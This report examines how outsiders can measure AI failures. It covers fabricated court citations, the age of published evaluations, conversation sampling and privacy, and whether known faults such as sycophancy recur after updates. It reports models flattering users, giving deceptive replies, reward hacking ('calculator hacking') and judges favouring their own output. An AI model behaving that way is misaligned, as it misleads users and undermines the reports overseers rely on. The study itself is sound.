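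The software around a model affects coding agents too. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave agents instructions that contradicted the documentation they had been given. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the instructions without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies when it ran in Google's tool, and in all six when it ran in OpenCode. Six replies are very few, but tests like these are cheap to repeat. Parikh's API tests cost a median of three cents per model, so an outsider could run the same questions every week and notice when an endpoint changes.

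### Fabricated citations in court

Outsiders can see invented legal citations more easily than most other failures because courts check them. In 2023 a New York judge penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, as Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. The opposing side has a strong reason to look up each cited case, and can settle whether it exists.

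Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known database of such cases. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gives an earlier count of 712, about 90% of them decided in 2025.

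A fabricated citation reaches the database only if the person filing it misses the error, someone else notices it, and the court discusses it in a decision. Charlotin then has to find that decision, which he does through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the court must normally have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed, and he doesn't try to track every fake citation.

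Even the last step can fail for trivial reasons. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes an alert to find these cases in the legal database Westlaw. The alert stopped working around the time Westlaw changed the wording of its warning to readers.

### Why more cases need not mean more errors

In this invented example, the number of recorded cases rises fivefold while AI-assisted filings become half as likely to contain a fabricated citation.

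| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Share with a fabricated citation | 2% | 1% |
| Filings with a fabricated citation | 400 | 1,000 |
| Share of those that a court writes about | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded cases | 40 | 200 |

Use of AI in American courts has grown quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in almost none of the Santa Clara County complaints examined from 2022, but in more than a third of those from 2026. The exact share is uncertain, because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. People without lawyers, who account for most of Charlotin's cases, are also filing more. Their share of federal civil cases stayed at about 11% for two decades, then reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025, according to The Decoder.

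*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) measured error rates by giving the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. About 25% of citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated or attached the wrong name to a case. The rate was 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Recorded court cases increased every year, both while the error rate was falling and after it rose again.

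The number of new cases has since started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and he may be right. But lawyers may also be checking more carefully, though Garner points out in *Bryan Garner on Words* that no bar survey tracks whether they are. Or judges could have stopped writing about the error because it no longer surprises them.

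Database lookups also miss subtler mistakes, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's argument. *Is this Citation on Point?* identifies this as the harder problem. If assistants now invent fewer cases but misdescribe more real ones, the count could fall without filings becoming more accurate.

### Counting errors in all documents

Measuring how often filings contain invalid citations requires checking filings without them too. Sobel, Liu and Park checked millions of filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), about 6% of citations were defective in every year, including the years before ChatGPT.

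AI may still have added errors. If assistants supplied a tenth of all citations and invented 3% of those, the overall defect rate would rise by about 0.3 percentage points, which is easy to miss when people already get 6% wrong. The researchers stress that hallucinations are hard to tell from human error at this scale. Their result does show that a court can't infer AI use from a bad citation alone.

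The same approach worked better for scientific papers, where the background error rate is lower. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against large publication databases. The share they couldn't match was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. They attributed the excess over the earlier level to AI, and estimated that by August 2025 assistants had invented 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts social science and law papers.

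Moderators and journals catch few of these errors. An estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv passed its moderators. Of the unmatched references in a set of biology preprints, 85.3% remained when a journal published the paper. Zhao and colleagues measured how often invented references survive in papers, not how often assistants invent them. Assistants must invent them at a higher rate, since authors write many references themselves and remove some of the invented ones.

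### Deciding what counts as an AI incident

Other databases have looser rules than Charlotin's. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts confirmed, suspected and disputed errors together, and warns that an entry doesn't prove that anyone used AI. People representing themselves account for 64% of the entries and lawyers for 18%. Lee notes that these shares don't show which group makes errors more often, because the tracker doesn't record how many filings each group made.

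An AI incident tracker can also attribute an error to AI without good evidence. In December 2026 Nebraska's Supreme Court found that a brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer denied that anyone had used generative AI to write that section, which doesn't prove that no one did, and the court didn't determine where the citations came from. The company Axis Intelligence nonetheless listed the case among 48 documented AI incidents and named generative AI as the system responsible, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026).

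Court decisions about AI in general cover different harms. *Visible to the Court* (2026) found that US federal opinions involving AI had more than doubled since 2023, but only 12.87% of them concerned generative AI. Someone who acts on a wrong answer about a tax deadline is unlikely to sue, and a settled case may leave no opinion.

### How old the published evidence is

By the time a study appears, users have often switched to another model. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models, the latest from 28 November 2026. At publication, the newest model in each had been out for a median of 474 days. In 2026, 68.7% of the publications tested only models at least a year old, and 97.0% of those whose model had an identifiable successor appeared after the successor's release.

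Faster peer review would help only a little. For journal articles with known dates, the model was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. For preprints, the median model age was 218 days when they appeared. The sample leans towards medicine and doesn't include every paper, so other fields may differ.

An old study's failure rate describes a product that many people no longer use. Even the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, which tested ChatGPT in October 2025, came out six months later, in April 2026. An old study can still be right about the mechanism behind an error, and a successor model may have the same fault.

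### What outsiders would need, and the privacy objection

To estimate how often users encounter a failure, outsiders would need a random sample of conversations, or a way to run their own grader on one. They would also need to know which model, system prompt and tools produced each reply, and when each of these changed. Kirgis and colleagues make a more modest request for an endpoint that behaves as much like the chat product as possible, including the router that moves sensitive conversations to a reasoning model.

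Developers could disclose some useful information, such as the share of traffic on each topic, without revealing anything about individuals. Suppose 40% of donated conversations are about relationships and 60% are about software, and failures appear in 8% of the relationship conversations and 1% of the software ones. The overall failure rate is 3.8%. If the developer disclosed that relationships make up only 10% of its traffic and software the rest, researchers could adjust the estimate to 1.7%, though they still couldn't correct for donors who had withheld their worst conversations.

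Releasing the conversations themselves would raise serious privacy concerns. People tell assistants about illnesses, debts and affairs, and often about other people who never agreed to share that information. Removing names may not be enough, because an employer, a small town and a rare disease can together identify someone. Removing names can also distort the measurement, as OpenAI suspects happened with GPT-5.5.

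Researchers can ask for consent instead. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a data company paid people who chose to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories. The researchers received the histories without direct identifiers, allowed only their team to access them and published only aggregate results. This respects the participants' wishes, but it brings back the selection problem, since people with the most sensitive conversations have the most reason to refuse.

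A developer could instead run an outside researcher's grader on its own servers and release only the counts, an approach similar to Clio's. The researcher would have to trust that the sample was random and complete, unless an independent auditor with access to the servers could check. Very small counts might still identify individuals, so the developer would probably have to withhold figures for the rarest failures.

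## Do failures disappear once they are known?

Many published failures fade in newer models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. The findings range from miscounted letters to flattery and cultural bias.

For each finding, the two Stanford researchers ran the same set-up on every model and fitted a trend line to the results by release date. They compared the line's value on 30 September 2026 with the effect in the original paper. On the resulting scale, 1 means the effect is as strong as originally reported and 0 means it is gone. They call a finding *expired* if no more than a fifth of the effect remains.

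| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Inventing citations, miscounting letters, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | False statements on niche subjects, invented software packages |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Praise that follows the user's preference, model judges favouring their own output, uneven choice of "random" numbers |

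The best models now almost never invent references. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented citations, though some still did. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary with the same title as the study, Turner (2026) reports that the leading models are at or near zero.

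A failure can count as "expired" without having disappeared. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so the finding would have expired even if about one citation in nine were still fake. The verdict also depends on the trend across all 20 models, so a failure can expire while remaining strong in some of them.

Repeating a test also shows only whether models still fail that test. A model can learn to withstand "Are you sure?" and still give way to someone who argues better. Parikh compared four years of releases and also found that whether a model holds its position under pressure varies with its generation. Yet the 2026 models that Tang and colleagues tested accepted a false premise in most conversations when a simulated user kept inventing new arguments.

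### How long a failure lasts

Failures that have since disappeared lasted an average of about 16 months after publication, according to a Russian news report on the study (Gubailovsky, 2026, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*). Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the problem, but a tendency to describe Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

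The 16-month average underestimates how long a newly discovered failure will last, because it counts only failures that have disappeared. Suppose researchers publish five failures. One disappears after 12 months, another after 20, and three remain after three years. The average for the two that disappeared is 16 months, even though most of the five are still there. Gubailovsky also reports that about 60% of the failures were still visible two years after publication, so the typical failure lasts longer than two years.

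Users may also have been encountering a failure for some time before anyone published it, since most of the evaluations in Gabashvili's sample tested only models more than a year old.

Most of the expired findings were failures of ability, while those that persisted or grew were mostly matters of preference and judgement. A more capable model stops miscounting letters whether or not anyone has complained, but greater capability needn't reduce flattery if training rewards it. Queen and Zou's results don't show how much publicity helped, because all 50 findings were well known. Measuring that would require comparing them with failures that developers hadn't heard of.

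### Is sycophancy falling or growing?

Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception expired, including the best-known one, that models abandon correct answers when challenged. The only sycophancy finding that strengthened was that models adjust their praise to match the user's stated preference. Gubailovsky's headline, which translates as "AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more", is therefore too broad in its claim about flattery.

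OpenAI reported a large fall in sycophancy when it launched GPT-5. In early A/B tests on real traffic, gpt-5-main's replies were sycophantic 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o's for free users, and 75% less often for paying users. On a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic, the sycophancy score fell by 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. OpenAI called the traffic figures preliminary and didn't give the underlying rates, so a 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%.

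The OpenAI and Stanford results can both be right. In this invented example, users show an assistant their poems, and half say they like what they wrote.

| Share of poems the assistant praises | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| User likes the poem | 90% | 60% |
| User dislikes the poem | 70% | 20% |
| All poems | 80% | 40% |
| Gap between the two groups | 20 points | 40 points |

The new model praises half as many poems, but its praise depends twice as much on what the user wants to hear. A developer that counted flattering replies would report a large improvement, even though a researcher who measured that dependence would find that sycophancy had doubled.

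The two results also cover different models and periods. OpenAI compared one new model with its predecessor in the summer of 2025, while Queen and Zou fitted a trend to eight developers' models up to September 2026. Independent evidence supports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT improved. When Kirgis and colleagues used the ChatGPT website to hold long conversations about delusions, GPT-5 scored 53% lower on sycophancy than GPT-4o.

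The evidence that model judges prefer their own output has also strengthened. This preference affects how far we can trust reported improvements, because developers use models to grade other models, often from the same family. A grader can more easily favour replies that resemble its own when it scores tone or flattery than when it checks each claim on the web, which gives it an external standard.

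### What the remedies cost

The fastest remedies change the least about the model. Rolling back an update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, also removes the update's improvements and brings back the older version's faults. A company can rewrite a system prompt even faster, but OpenAI notes that this has a more limited effect than changing the later stages of training.

OpenAI therefore changed the reward for GPT-5. It collected the model's replies to conversations representative of real use, scored each for sycophancy and used the scores as a training signal. But a model trained this way learns to avoid only the sycophancy that the scorer detects. If the scorer penalises open praise but misses withheld criticism, the model can score well by dropping compliments without mentioning the flaw in a user's business plan.

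Making an assistant sound less warm doesn't solve the problem either. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues on advice about personal conflicts, a neutral tone didn't reduce the effect of affirming replies, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. The effect came from the model taking the user's side. Developers also can't count on users to report the harm. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said people know models flatter them but don't realise that this makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic" (Stanford University, 2026).

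Training a model to abstain reduces false answers but usually also removes some correct ones, as it did in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. OpenAI let its small models abstain far more often than its large ones. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions, while gpt-5-thinking declined 5% and its predecessor, o3, declined none.

### Errors that nobody reported

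A developer can also retrain a model on the errors that users flag, but this may fix those errors and leave the rest. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 errors a day, 200 of them obvious and 800 plausible. If users report 10% of the obvious errors and 1% of the plausible ones, the developer gets 28 reports a day, 20 of them about obvious errors. Retraining on these reports might then remove 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the plausible ones.

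The assistant now makes 740 errors a day, and users report about nine of them. Reports have fallen by two-thirds, but errors by only a quarter. The remaining errors are harder to notice, so each is more likely to mislead someone.

Whether a known failure disappears depends largely on what the model learns from the correction. If a user reports a wrong visa deadline, training on the right date may teach the model that date without making it more likely to check other deadlines. To change the habit of answering without checking, a developer has to train the model on many kinds of question, then test it on kinds left out of the training.

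OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit when it can't complete a task, and this seems to have helped much more in situations like those in training than in others. When an image was missing, which was one such situation, gpt-5-thinking gave about 90% fewer deceptive replies than o3. OpenAI also ran both models on AbstentionBench, a wider collection of questions that are vague, badly posed or impossible to answer. gpt-5-thinking answered 47% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 56% for o3, a relative reduction of only 16%. The two tests also differ in difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive.

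### Have efforts against sycophancy made models too sceptical?

A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on a test of whether it gives way to users, but it would also reject valid corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training against sycophancy makes models more likely to reject such corrections, using four small open models and four sets of questions. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. When the model answered wrongly, it received a passage supporting the right answer, presented either as a reference note or as the user's own claim.

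The team then trained each model to keep its correct answers under pressure, using pairs of replies in which one was better than the other. After training, the models abandoned correct answers less often in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, the model also accepted evidence less often in at least one of its two forms. Some of these losses were only a percentage point or two, but others were severe. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often after training, but it corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often when shown a reference note.

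Ma and colleagues avoided this damage by training the same model both to resist pressure and to accept evidence. It then gave way 26.4 percentage points less often on those questions and became slightly better at using the note. This joint training improved both abilities in nine of the 16 combinations. The worst results came from Qwen3 8B, which had little to gain because it had rarely given way before the training.

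Larger commercial models show a similar pattern. When Shapira and colleagues instructed them to be less sycophantic, the instructions that most reduced how often a model followed users also tended to most reduce how often it followed reliable sources (the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87).

Opus 5 gave way to users far less often than Sonnet 5 did, but by one measure it also distinguished less between users and reliable sources. It adopted suggestions from reliable sources only six percentage points more often than suggestions from users, compared with 20 points for Sonnet 5.

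Some of the apparent trade-off may come from tests that cut the model's reasoning short. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that suppressing sycophancy also suppressed self-correction when a model couldn't finish reasoning. When it had enough room, the two no longer fell together, and self-correction became the larger effect. The paper recommends reporting both, and checking a break-even condition before calling users' objections harmful. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time and abandons 10% of its right answers when challenged. It loses eight correct answers per hundred questions, and breaks even if it gains eight by correcting 40% of its wrong answers.

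The worry about overcorrection is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't establish that it has happened to the assistants people use. Ma and colleagues trained much smaller models, and Shapira and colleagues compared finished products without knowing how training contributed to their differences. If an assistant rejects a true report about last week's election, the cause could be too much training against sycophancy or an old knowledge cutoff.

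### How an update can bring an old failure back

Later training can undo a fix because a model does not store each fix separately. Each round adjusts behaviour that earlier rounds shaped, and a new reward can outweigh an old penalty. Suppose a flattering reply gains 0.3 points for pleasing the user and loses 0.5 for flattery. An update then adds a reward based on thumbs-up ratings, which gives flattering replies another 0.3 points. Their total rises from −0.2 to 0.1, so training makes flattery more common even though the penalty has not changed. OpenAI gave much the same explanation for the flattery that followed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

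Calculator hacking became more common again in GPT-5.4, although OpenAI was by then checking for it. Liu and colleagues found that faulty legal citations also became more common again in GPT-5.1. The launch of GPT-5 brought less sycophancy and fewer factual errors, but OpenAI reported that gpt-5-main did worse than GPT-4o on some tests of hateful and sexual content and had become worse at putting the developer's instructions ahead of the user's.

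A fixed failure can return unnoticed when developers stop publishing results from the test for it. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said it planned to stop publishing results from its standard test of prohibited content, because recent models passed it almost perfectly and it no longer showed small changes. A harder test is better for measuring progress, but without the old results, outsiders can't see whether a new model fails questions that earlier models passed.
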